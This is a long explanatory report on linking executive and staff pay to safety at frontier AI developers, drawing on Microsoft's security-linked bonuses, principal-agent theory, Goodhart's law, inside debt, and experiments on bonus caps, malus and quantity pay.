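# Tying executive and employee pay to safety at AI developers

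## How pay is built, and the proposals to tie it to safety

Safety-linked pay ties part of what executives and employees earn to how safely their company operates. Oil, mining and chemical companies have long included injury rates in managers' bonuses, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years. People have since raised the idea for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. A framework only works if people inside the company apply it even when that means giving something up, and how much they are paid, and for what, may affect whether they do.

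### The parts of a pay package

Salary is the fixed part of pay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has a base salary of $2.5 million a year, according to a Seattle Times figure cited in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* That was less than 3% of his pay in the latest year. An annual bonus, usually paid in cash, depends on targets the board sets. A manager with a target bonus of $100,000 might get $150,000 after an excellent year and nothing after a poor one. For each measure, the board typically sets a threshold below which that measure pays nothing, a target, and a maximum above which better results earn nothing more.

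Technology companies tend to pay their senior people mostly in equity. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to deliver a share once the holder meets stated conditions, such as years of service. An engineer who joins with 400 RSUs on a four-year schedule receives 100 shares a year. If she leaves after two years, she keeps the 200 shares that have vested (become her own) and loses the other 200. Some awards depend on results as well as time. All of Nadella's yearly stock award depends on performance measures, according to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document a listed company sends its shareholders before they vote.

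A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it magnifies movements in the share price. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and the share trades at $120, so using the option yields $20. If the share rises 25% to $150, an RSU holder's stake also grows 25%, while the option holder's gain goes from $20 to $50. If the share instead falls to $60, the RSU holder loses half her money, but the option holder loses only the $20, however far the price drops. Options therefore give their holders more reason to favor risk than plain shares do.

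Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so some companies hold tender offers, organised sales in which holders may sell some of their shares for cash at a set price. An employee with 1,000 vested shares might sell 200 of them at $300 each and receive $60,000. These sales matter a good deal at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The price in a tender offer reflects what investors expect of the company, so a change in those expectations affects what staff can get for their shares long before any listing.

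Deferral means paying an award years after it was earned. For example, a trader with a $900,000 bonus for 2026 might receive $300,000 in each of the three following years. If her trades collapse in 2028, the bank can cancel the last instalment (malus) or demand the first one back (clawback). Malus is easier because the employer still has the money. A clawback also applies only to the events specified in the policy. Microsoft's policy allows the company to recover executives' pay after a restatement of its accounts or after misconduct, so it would seem not to cover a product that did harm although nobody had broken a rule.

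The safety weight of a bonus is the share that depends on safety targets. If the weight is 10%, a manager with a $100,000 target bonus who misses every safety target loses $10,000. A gate is a condition that the company must meet before it pays any of an award, whatever the other results. If the safety targets were a gate, the same manager would lose the full $100,000. Companies often class safety targets as ESG (environmental, social and governance) targets.

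### Who decides

A compensation committee made up of directors sets executive pay. Microsoft's committee designs the pay programme with advice from a consulting firm independent of management. It approves target pay for the top executives other than chief executive Satya Nadella after hearing his recommendations, and the board's independent members approve Nadella's pay. The committee chooses the performance measures and sets their thresholds and maximums, so it can add a safety weight or a gate at any yearly review.

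Shareholders of listed American companies then vote on executive pay, but the vote ("say on pay") is advisory and the board may ignore it. Shareholders rarely reject the pay. At Microsoft's 2024 annual meeting, over 91% of the votes cast supported it. Private companies hold no such vote and don't have to publish a proxy statement, so outsiders may never learn whether their executives have safety targets.

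The committee is limited in two ways that matter for AI. First, it mostly deals with a handful of executives, whereas many of the people whose caution is important are lower in the company. The clearest example is risk evaluators, the employees who decide whether a model is safe to train or release, or whose work informs that decision. Second, if the committee makes pay less generous or less certain to promote safety, rivals may hire away the people it wanted to make careful. Microsoft describes the market for technology talent as "hyper-competitive".

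### Four proposals

The most familiar proposal is to put safety targets into bonuses, and Microsoft has adopted a version of it for cybersecurity. After a Chinese state-affiliated group broke into its email service in 2023, a US government review board criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. A month later its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that "culture change requires accountability" (*Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, 2024). On this view, the money matters partly because it shows other employees what leaders will be held accountable for. Smith wrote in an addendum to that testimony, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions*, that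 from July 2024 the committee's view of an executive's work on cybersecurity would decide one-third of the individual-performance part of the bonus. Managers would also consider security in every employee's review and bonus.

The proposal to defer pay and take it back after harm comes from banking. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, urged banks to adopt it in 2009. A bonus rewards this year's profit, but the losses from a reckless loan may arrive years later, so the bank should hold back a substantial part of the bonus until the results are in. Applied to AI, the argument would be that a team should not receive its full bonus at launch, because criminals may find the model's worst use two years later. This argument assumes that the harm appears before the last instalment is due and that someone can trace it to a decision.

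Other reformers would change the equity itself. Some want executives to hold shares for longer, reasoning that people who cannot sell soon will care what an accident does to the price. Microsoft requires its chief executive to own stock worth 15 times his salary and says this helps discourage excessive risk-taking. By contrast, some AI safety researchers have urged developers to pay risk evaluators in cash, since an evaluator who holds shares may lose money by raising an alarm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, does not call for cash pay, but it lists incentives that "encourage an unbiased assessment" of systemic risk among the signs of a healthy risk culture. Under the code, the executive who monitors risk at a larger company must not also run research or product development. The code's safety chapter applies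 only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

Others would leave pay alone and put pressure on the company as a whole through law, liability and outside inspection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The insurer would price each developer's risk, monitor its conduct and refuse cover to those that fall short. Trout concedes that insurance also weakens a company's own incentive to take care, so the scheme reduces harm only where the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the research.) Trout lists managers' preference for short-term profit among the distortions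 that insurers might correct, and so accepts part of the reasoning behind pay reform while proposing a different remedy.

Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence, had also gained supporters by October 2026, though Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and promised to admit them to Anthropic whatever other companies did. WYSO reported that Altman said OpenAI would follow. These measures could be combined with changes to bonuses, but their supporters expect more from regulators, courts and inspectors, who do not depend on the board's goodwill.

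### A small target beside a large stake

Every proposal that works through pay faces the problem that equity gains can be much larger than the safety incentive. The value of a developer's equity depends on revenue and investors' expectations, and both tend to rise when the company releases stronger models sooner. An engineer with $3 million in shares and a $100,000 bonus, a tenth of it tied to safety, would gain $600,000 if an early release raised the share price by 20%, but would lose only $10,000 for missing every safety target.

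Real pay packages can be as lopsided. For Microsoft's chief executive, individual performance determines 30% of the cash bonus, and security makes up a third of that, or a tenth of the bonus. Because equity makes up 83% of his target pay and salary takes some of the rest, the security assessment decides less than 2% of the total. The security weight may still have an effect, because executives care about their standing with the board, and a bad security assessment can hurt them more than losing the money attached to it. But anyone who expects the money alone to change executives' behavior has to explain how 2% of pay would outweigh 83%.

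Equity can also encourage caution, because a disaster that customers, courts or regulators blamed on a developer would hurt its shareholders, including staff. The effect on a release decision depends on how likely the company is to be blamed and whether shareholders expect to have sold by then. Shares also cannot fall below zero, so once they are worthless, shareholders lose nothing more, however much further damage others suffer. This is one reason advocates of liability want it backed by compulsory insurance.

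Raising the safety weight would improve the proportions, but safety at an AI developer is also hard to measure. A factory can count injuries, whereas the harms that most worry AI researchers are rare or have never happened, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the company was careful. A board would have to tie pay to something easier to measure, such as tests finished, safeguards installed or incidents reported, and each of these can change without any change in safety.

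Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for moving it. If a school pays its teachers for higher test scores, some will drill pupils on the test, which will raise scores without increasing the pupils' knowledge.

Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans*, a review by the consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, found 58 companies that included AI in executive incentives. Only 12% of those used an explicit AI metric, and most rewarded adopting AI or building the ability to use it. Haggerty points out that a deployment target can pay executives for rolling out tools that nobody meaningfully uses. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it based bonuses on the number of safety tests run, or on a low incident count, which staff can achieve by reporting fewer incidents.

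Boards can make targets harder to game by relying on judgement rather than numbers, as Microsoft does when its committee assesses security work on indicators such as risk reduction and a "security mindset culture". But the result then depends on directors who hear about security largely from the people they are assessing. Haggerty notes the same tradeoff for AI goals in general, where judgement-based assessments are more flexible but less precise.

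### The evidence available

Evidence on whether safety-linked pay works comes from several fields. Economists have modelled how people respond when an employer pays for a task that is easy to measure alongside one that is not. Experimenters have varied rewards and observed how participants behaved. Statistical studies compare companies with and without safety or ESG targets, though firms that choose such targets may differ in other ways. Banking has had deferral and clawback rules for years, and accident investigators have examined the bonus plans of companies after explosions and spills. The AI industry provides pay disclosures by listed developers and examples of how staff acted when their financial interests conflicted with their judgement. Theory about AI safety investment has so far tended to treat the company as a single decision-maker. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026)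 presents a model in which audits and fines raise a provider's safety spending and somewhat reduce its profits, but the model leaves out managers' pay. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of safety-linked pay at an AI developer.

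## What economic theory predicts about paying for safety

Economists have long studied how to pay people for work that an employer can only partly measure. Their models leave out much, including pride and reputation, so they predict the direction of an effect better than its size. They show how a safety bonus could fail or do harm, and which other forms of pay might work better.

### Paying for one task out of several

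Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides her effort among several tasks. Let t be the list of her efforts. They cost her C(t), in tiredness and lost time, and bring her employer B(t). The employer can't see the effort itself, only a list of measurements x = t + ε, where ε is random error. Pay follows a straight line:

w = αᵀx + β

Here w is total pay, β is the fixed salary and α is a list of pay rates, one for each measurement. The term αᵀx is the sum of the measurements, each multiplied by its rate.

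The employee dislikes uncertain pay, and r stands for how strongly. She values her pay at its average amount minus ½rαᵀΣα, where Σ is a table (the covariance matrix) that records how large the measurement errors are and how far they move together. The employer has to make up for this with a higher salary, so high pay rates on unreliable measures are expensive. The best contract makes the joint gain, B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, as large as possible, given that the employee adds effort to each task until one more unit costs her exactly what it pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is

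α = (I + r[C]Σ)⁻¹B′

B′ lists what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. [C] is the table of second derivatives of the cost C, which shows how quickly each task becomes more tiring and how much work on one task makes another more tiring. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 is the matrix equivalent of dividing.

With a single task, the formula becomes α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²), where C″ is the second derivative of the cost and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If a unit of effort is worth $100 and rC″σ² equals 1, the employer should pay $50 for it. If the variance is nine times as large, the rate falls to $10.

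The result that matters most for safety concerns two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. The best rate for the measured task is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The subscripts refer to the two tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the second task loses when the first gains a unit. Suppose an engineer divides her time between finishing features on schedule, which her manager can count, and following up strange results from a model's tests, which he can't measure. Every extra hour on features takes half an hour from following up strange results, and an hour of either is worth $100 to the company. The extra hour on features then has a net value of $50, and the company should pay no more than that for it, even if it can count features without error. If an hour of following up strange results is worth $300 instead, the net value is minus $50, and the company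 would gain if she did less feature work.

A fixed salary can work better than any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work willingly up to some limit without a bonus, that an hour of work takes the same effort on any task, and that the job is worthless to the employer if the employee neglects the unmeasured task altogether. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads her to spend all her time on it. With a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer one task, so she will divide her hours as the employer asks. Under these assumptions, a fixed salary is best even for an employee who doesn't mind risk.

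The pay rate depends partly on whether the tasks compete. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a higher rate. For example, writing up every test might help an evaluator notice what is odd about the results, and a bonus for finished reports would then improve her judgement too. A board would have to know whether the tasks compete or help each other for its own staff. Experiments have tested how far people shift their effort between tasks, but a board can't easily run one on its own evaluators.

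Firms seem to hold back incentives where work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where companies tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when they found it hard to measure aspects of a seller's performance. In fast food, franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. These choices don't prove that strong bonuses would have done damage where firms avoided them.

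An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second is possible. At an AI developer, equity strongly rewards work that investors can see, such as a successful release. A board that wants more care might therefore achieve more by weakening that reward than by adding a small bonus for safety tests. The bonus could backfire if staff ran more tests and thought less about the results.

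Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. This supports paying risk evaluators differently from product engineers. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. An engineer who builds an AI model, for example, makes many decisions that affect its safety before any evaluator sees it.

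Economic theory predicts that where rewards have to be weak, employers will rely more on rules about what staff may do. For example, a developer might forbid anyone to release a model until certain tests are complete, instead of relying on pay.

### How a measure stops working

In the basic model, an employee neglects work her employer doesn't pay for, but her measured results are real. Under Goodhart's law, the measured results themselves become misleading. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but a board would need different remedies for them.

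Regressional failure comes from luck. Suppose a company gives a bonus to whichever of its 20 teams has the best safety score, and the score reflects both care and chance. The winning team is probably careful, but it has probably been lucky too. If care and luck vary equally among the teams and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the winner's care will on average be only half as far above the norm as its score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this affects every inexact measure. It is the mildest problem, since the board can reduce it by averaging scores over several years or paying less for each point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it with choosing basketball players by height alone, since tall players are better on average but the tallest is unlikely to be the best.

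In extremal failure, a measure tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not beyond it. Developers that run 50 safety tests on a model may well be more careful than those that run 10. But no one has observed that relationship anywhere near 5,000 tests, and if a bonus pushes a company to run that many, its staff may have no time left to read the results.

The error in a safety score can be large enough that a higher score means a worse outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, pursuing the measure does little damage. If the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal, then the goal falls as the measure rises among the highest scores. This is an argument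 for a low cap on pay tied to a safety score, so that nobody earns more by pushing the score to an extreme. It is hard to know in advance which kind of distribution the discrepancy in a safety score has.

Causal failure occurs when the person in charge acts on a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. A board might notice that developers with many safety staff have fewer incidents, and tie the chief executive's bonus to the number of safety staff. But managers who took safety seriously may have caused both, by hiring safety staff and listening to them. The chief executive can now reach the target by hiring people whom nobody listens to. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the board was mistaken about what prevents incidents.

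Adversarial failure happens when people with their own goals respond to the scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a company paid engineers for each security flaw they found, some might leave flaws in their code to find later, or split one flaw into five reports. Others might simply cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving students the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating. Averaging scores or capping the bonus would not stop cheating, so the board would need someone independent to check the figures.

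### Judgement instead of a formula

A board can also base pay on a subjective assessment, as Microsoft's compensation committee does for security work. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed such pay in a 1994 article on subjective performance measures. A court can't enforce a promise to reward an employee's good judgement, because nobody can prove whether it was good. The employee has to trust the employer, who has a reason to keep the promise if the two will deal with each other for years, since breaking it would make later promises worthless.

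Basing bonuses on the employer's judgement reduces the multitask problem because the employer can reward work that isn't measured. An evaluator who spent three weeks on a strange result and prevented a bad release could receive a large bonus even if she finished fewer tests than her colleagues. The employer can also correct a formula by reducing a bonus when the figures look good for bad reasons.

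An employer will keep a promise to pay a bonus only while the employee's trust is worth more than the bonus. If that trust is worth $200,000 a year to the company and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the trust is worth $2 million in total, and a promise of a larger bonus is not credible. A company that expects its market to be settled within a few years discounts the future more heavily. At 50% a year, the same trust is worth only $400,000. A close race might therefore make a developer's promises less believable when it most needs careful staff.

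Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found that a good pay formula can undermine bonuses based on judgement. If the employer could manage well enough with the formula alone, it has less to lose by breaking its promise to pay those bonuses.

### What an accident-free year reveals

When accidents are rare, a year without one is weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% risk of a serious accident each year and a careless firm has a 5% risk. The careful firm has a 99% chance of an accident-free year and the careless firm has a 95% chance, a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 to 1. A director who initially thought her firm was equally likely to be careful or careless would be 51% confident that it was careful after a year without an accident.

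A clean safety record becomes strong evidence of care only slowly. The chance of ten clean years in a row is about 90% for the careful firm and 60% for the careless one. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 leave the director 60% confident that the firm is careful, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 73 clean years. An accident is much stronger evidence, favouring "careless" by 5 to 1, but most careless firms will get through most years without one.

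Paying for a clean record is expensive when care only slightly raises the chance of one. Suppose that being careful costs a manager $100,000 a year, in extra work and lost bonuses, and raises her chance of an accident-free year from 95% to 99%. A bonus for accident-free years must then be at least $2.5 million to make care worth her while, since 4% of $2.5 million is $100,000. Her employer would pay that bonus in most years even if she were careless.

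The company could create the same incentive more cheaply with a penalty. A careful manager who stood to lose $2.5 million after an accident would lose only $25,000 a year on average. This is a large part of the case for malus and clawbacks. The penalty works only if she has $2.5 million that the company can still take when the accident happens.

AI developers are in a worse position than this example in some ways. Nobody knows the yearly risk of a catastrophe at a careful developer or a careless one, so a board can't calculate how strongly a year without a catastrophe suggests that its company is careful. The risk also changes with each new model, so ten years without a catastrophe would mostly be evidence about systems that the company no longer sells.

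One solution is to measure smaller events that happen more often. If a careful firm has a 10% chance of a serious near miss each year and a careless one has a 50% chance, a year without a near miss is 1.8 times as likely at the careful firm. That is about as much evidence of care as 14 years without an accident. However, staff can lower any incident count, including this one, by reporting fewer incidents.

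### When the owners' loss is smaller than the harm

Even if a board solved all these problems and its managers did exactly what was best for the shareholders, the result could be dangerous, because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose.

A hypothetical release has a 99% chance of adding 10% to a firm's value and a 1% chance of destroying the firm and doing harm to outsiders worth 50 times the firm's value. The owners expect to gain 9.9% of the firm's value (99% of 10%) and lose 1% (1% of 100%), so the release is worth 8.9% of the firm's value to them. For society as a whole, the expected harm to outsiders subtracts another 50% (1% of 50 times the firm's value), which brings the total to about −41%.

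Owners would accept this release even at a much higher risk, up to about a 9% chance of disaster, whereas society breaks even at about 0.2%. Between these two figures, a manager loyal to the owners would go ahead with a release that makes society poorer. The example leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, which would raise society's break-even point somewhat.

Longer holding periods for shares wouldn't solve this. They stop managers from selling before a disaster, but a manager who holds her shares to the end still has a stake only in the owners' gains and losses.

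To change her decision, the company would need to give her something else to lose. Suppose she holds $3 million in shares, so the release is worth $267,000 to her on average. She would turn it down only if she would also forfeit more than $26.7 million in a disaster. For her to weigh every such release as society would, the amount she would forfeit must be 50 times the value of her shares, or $150 million, because the outside harm is 50 times the firm's value. Few companies could arrange this for even one person, although a smaller sum would still discourage the riskiest releases.

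### Paying managers like lenders

Finance has an older version of this conflict, which economists call risk-shifting, in which the firm's lenders bear the loss. *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2010) traces the research on it back to Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm.

Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million, so its shares are worth $10 million. It can make a bet that will leave it with either $130 million or $50 million, with equal probability. The bet would lose the firm $10 million on average. But the shareholders would have $40 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so their stake would rise to $20 million on average. The lenders would receive either $90 million or $50 million, an average loss of $20 million. A manager with 1% of the shares would double their expected value,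 from $100,000 to $200,000, by making the bet.

Now suppose she also holds 1% of the debt. She has $1 million in total if she avoids the bet and $900,000 on average if she takes it, so she refuses. This is the idea behind "inside debt", the firm's debt that its own managers hold. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that it is better than a bonus that a manager receives only if the firm stays solvent. She loses that whole bonus in any bankruptcy, so once bankruptcy looks likely she has no reason to limit the damage. If she holds debt, she receives more when more is left for the lenders.

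In most cases they favour a tilt towards equity, rather than the equal proportions of debt and equity in the example, because equity gives managers more reason to work hard. They would tilt towards debt if bankruptcy is likely or if the manager's effort can raise the firm's value in liquidation.

Many executives already hold something similar in the form of pensions and deferred pay, which are debts the firm owes them. An executive whose pension is unsecured may lose it if the firm goes bankrupt. American companies have had to disclose these amounts since 2007. According to the summary of the theory that Small (2010) posted on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, some chief executives turned out to hold more debt in their firms than equity.

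Whether this makes them cautious depends on the details of the plans. The argument assumes that managers stay exposed to the firm's fortunes after they retire. *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) pointed out that earlier research had not tested this assumption. Some pension plans are funded and secured, according to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, and executives may be able to invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before retirement. In *Abandon ship*, Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues found evidence among American public companies consistent with their prediction that managers weaken the link between their inside debt and the company's stock in bad times, and that those who do so take more risk.

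Bolton and colleagues propose tying pay to a market price instead. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, and its yearly price, the spread, rises when traders think default is more likely. Under their contract, a bank's chief executive receives a salary, some shares and a payment that shrinks as the bank's spread rises. In their basic model, the weight on the spread, divided by the weight on the shares, should equal one plus the interest rate that the bank promises its lenders. The theory suits banks, which according to Bolton and colleagues finance at least 90% of their assets with debt, compared with about 40% at the average non-financial firm.

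The evidence comes from 27 banks that first disclosed their chief executives' pensions and deferred pay in 2007. After allowing for market movements, credit spreads fell more at banks whose chief executives had more of this pay relative to their equity. This suggests that traders expected those banks to take less risk. The sample is small, the analysis doesn't control for other differences between the banks, and the result doesn't show that the chief executives behaved differently.

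Bolton and colleagues also explain why shareholders might never adopt such a contract. Once the bank has borrowed, shareholders gain if the manager takes more risk, so they have a reason to rewrite her pay. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured savers don't demand higher interest from a risky bank. Bolton and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to require the contract. The same would presumably apply to AI, since the shareholders in the example above gain 8.9% from a release that a well-designed contract would stop.

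### A developer with little debt

An AI developer that raises most of its money by selling shares may have no traded debt and therefore no spread to use. Where a spread does exist, it reflects the chance that lenders go unpaid rather than the danger to the public. A developer could do great harm to the public and still repay its lenders, or go bankrupt from spending too much on data centres and harm nobody else. At a company as large and varied as Microsoft, the spread would probably depend mostly on its other businesses.

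A company can create inside debt without borrowing from anyone, by promising staff a fixed sum of cash in ten years. Staff would gain nothing from this promise if the share price rose, and would lose money if the company collapsed. But a developer with few other debts could pay staff in full after almost any accident that it survived, so the promise would discourage only decisions that might ruin the company. To cover lesser harms, the contract would have to specify the events after which staff forfeit the money, and someone would have to decide whether such an event had occurred.

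The closest equivalent to the spread might be the price of insurance. If governments required developers to insure against catastrophe, as Trout proposes, the premium would reflect an outside insurer's estimate of the harm a developer might do to others, and a board could reduce bonuses when it rose. No such premium exists yet, and it would be a poor guide if the insurer had little data or if the policy covered much less than the worst possible harm.

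Another approach is to reduce what people gain from winning. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by AI firms to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. In the race model they extend, each firm can move faster by cutting safety, and the leading firm cuts less if it has a bigger lead or if losing the race matters less to it. The leader's safety level, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, equals Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the lead in capability and e is how bad it is for a firm to see a rival win, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25.

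The pledge makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value. If firms pledge half the profits and regard donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, e falls to about 0.44, the leader's safety rises to 0.45, and the risk of disaster drops from 75% to 55%. These figures depend on a very simple model in which a disaster hurts all firms equally. Bova and colleagues propose a version of the pledge that takes effect only if every competitor has signed it.

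A board could apply the same idea to its own staff by capping what they can earn from their equity. However, in the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of destroying the firm, staff would still gain on average from the release unless the cap took away about nine-tenths of the upside. A cap that tight would make it easier for rivals to hire them away.

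## What controlled experiments show

Economic theory predicts that people will neglect work nobody pays for and take fewer risks when they have something to lose. Company records are a poor test of these predictions because firms choose their pay schemes and people choose their employers. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign the pay schemes at random, so if the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the pay must be the reason.

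### Paying for quantity

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model in factories. They studied 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five firms in Fujian, China. In some periods the workers could earn a bonus of about 40% of base pay for producing more, and in others they received only their usual pay. Managers checked quality lightly and couldn't tell who had made a faulty unit. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

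The bonus raised output by 16.2% on average, but also raised the defect rate by 72.4%. If 20 of every 1,000 units were faulty without the bonus, about 34 would be faulty with it.

Most of the decline in quality came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a fixed amount per unit raised their output by only 3.7%, probably because they were already working near their limit, and the change in their defect rate was not statistically significant. Risk evaluators on a fixed salary, with no reward for finishing more tests, are more like the hourly workers. A bonus for finished tests might make them work much faster but much less carefully.

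Workers may cut corners mainly where nobody can trace the bad work to them. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where a quantity bonus did not reduce quality on tasks whose quality managers could see. They also describe an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, who paid an economics journal's referees (the experts who assess submitted articles) to meet a deadline. The reports arrived faster, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the articles' authors became slightly shorter. A board could therefore reward speed more safely if someone could trace each missed warning to the person who missed it. At an AI developer, though, people may not discover a missed warning for months, if ever.

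A letter of encouragement with no money attached also raised the factory workers' output, by 9%, and the effect lasted the whole experimental session. So part of a bonus's effect may come from the attention that comes with it, which fits Microsoft's hope that tying pay to security would show staff what mattered.

### Capping and cancelling bonuses

*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018), a laboratory study published by the Bank of England, examined risk-taking. Participants first chose one of six assets in which to invest an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then chose from the same list on behalf of an imaginary bank, this time with the chance to earn real cash. One group's bonus rose in proportion to the asset's return. A second group had the same bonus up to a cap. A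 third group's bonus was subject to malus, so they lost it if the asset made a loss in the following period.

People with the proportional bonus took more risk with the bank's money than with their own. The cap and malus each reduced the share of people who chose high-risk assets. However, when participants received a bonus only if their return beat a high target, all three groups chose riskier assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. A cautious investment that couldn't reach the target would earn no bonus, so neither a cap nor malus gave anyone a reason to prefer it. Every participant faced the target after the simpler task, so the order of the tasks may explain some of the increase in risk-taking.

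The cap may also have discouraged effort. Participants could reveal up to 24 more assets by solving tedious sums, one asset for each correct answer. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, a poster, reported that 19.3% of the capped group attempted no sums, compared with 8.8% of the proportional group and 6.8% of the malus group. These percentages correspond to only 11, 5 and 4 people, based on the group sizes of 57, 57 and 59 given in *Changing risk-taking*, a later article about what seems to be the same experiment. The payments were also small, averaging £19.46 per participant, including a £10 fee for taking part.

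In a 2020 follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people took more risk when their pay depended on beating others, and that the cap and malus then did much less to restrain them. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023) point out in *Does the bonus cap work?* that the cap in this experiment limited total pay, whereas the cap that European regulators imposed limited only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay. An employer can get around the regulators' cap by raising salaries.

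*Peer information and risk taking under competitive and non competitive pay schemes* (Brown, Ryvkin and Brookins, 2017) found that relative pay reduced risk-taking when people knew nothing about their peers, but increased it when they could see their peers' choices or results. AI developers watch each other's releases closely, so they are more like the people who had this information.

Equity in an AI developer works partly like relative pay, because investors value a company more highly if it is ahead of its rivals. Adding malus to the cash bonus might therefore do little, as in the laboratory. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, similarly advise bank regulators to examine the incentives in the whole pay structure, not only compliance with the bonus rules. The result for teams is more encouraging, since a gate on everyone's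 bonus works in much the same way. But a laboratory team soon learns whether it has made a loss, while a developer may not learn for years that a release was a mistake.

### Rewarding good decisions, now or later

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked 206 loan officers from Indian banks, half of whom had at least ten years' experience, to judge real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. In each session an officer judged six files: four for loans that borrowers had repaid on time, one for a loan that had defaulted, and one for an application that the lender had rejected. The officers did not know these proportions.

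The researchers varied what the officers earned for each decision, in rupees:

| Pay scheme | Approving a good loan | Approving a bad loan | Declining a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay for quality | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Pay for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under the baseline scheme, an officer who approved all six files without reading them would earn 80 rupees, and one who judged every file correctly would earn 100. Under pay for volume, approving everything earned the maximum of 120. Under pay for quality, it earned nothing, because two bad loans cancelled out four good ones, while judging every file correctly earned 200. So an officer had much more to gain from reading the files carefully if her pay depended on quality.

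Officers largely followed these incentives. Compared with the baseline, pay for quality made them 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, and they approved only slightly fewer loans overall. Profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, about 3% of the size of a typical loan. Pay for volume raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, from 71%, and made the average approved loan less profitable. Officers paid for volume still rejected some loans, which Cole and colleagues take as a sign that the officers cared about their reputations.

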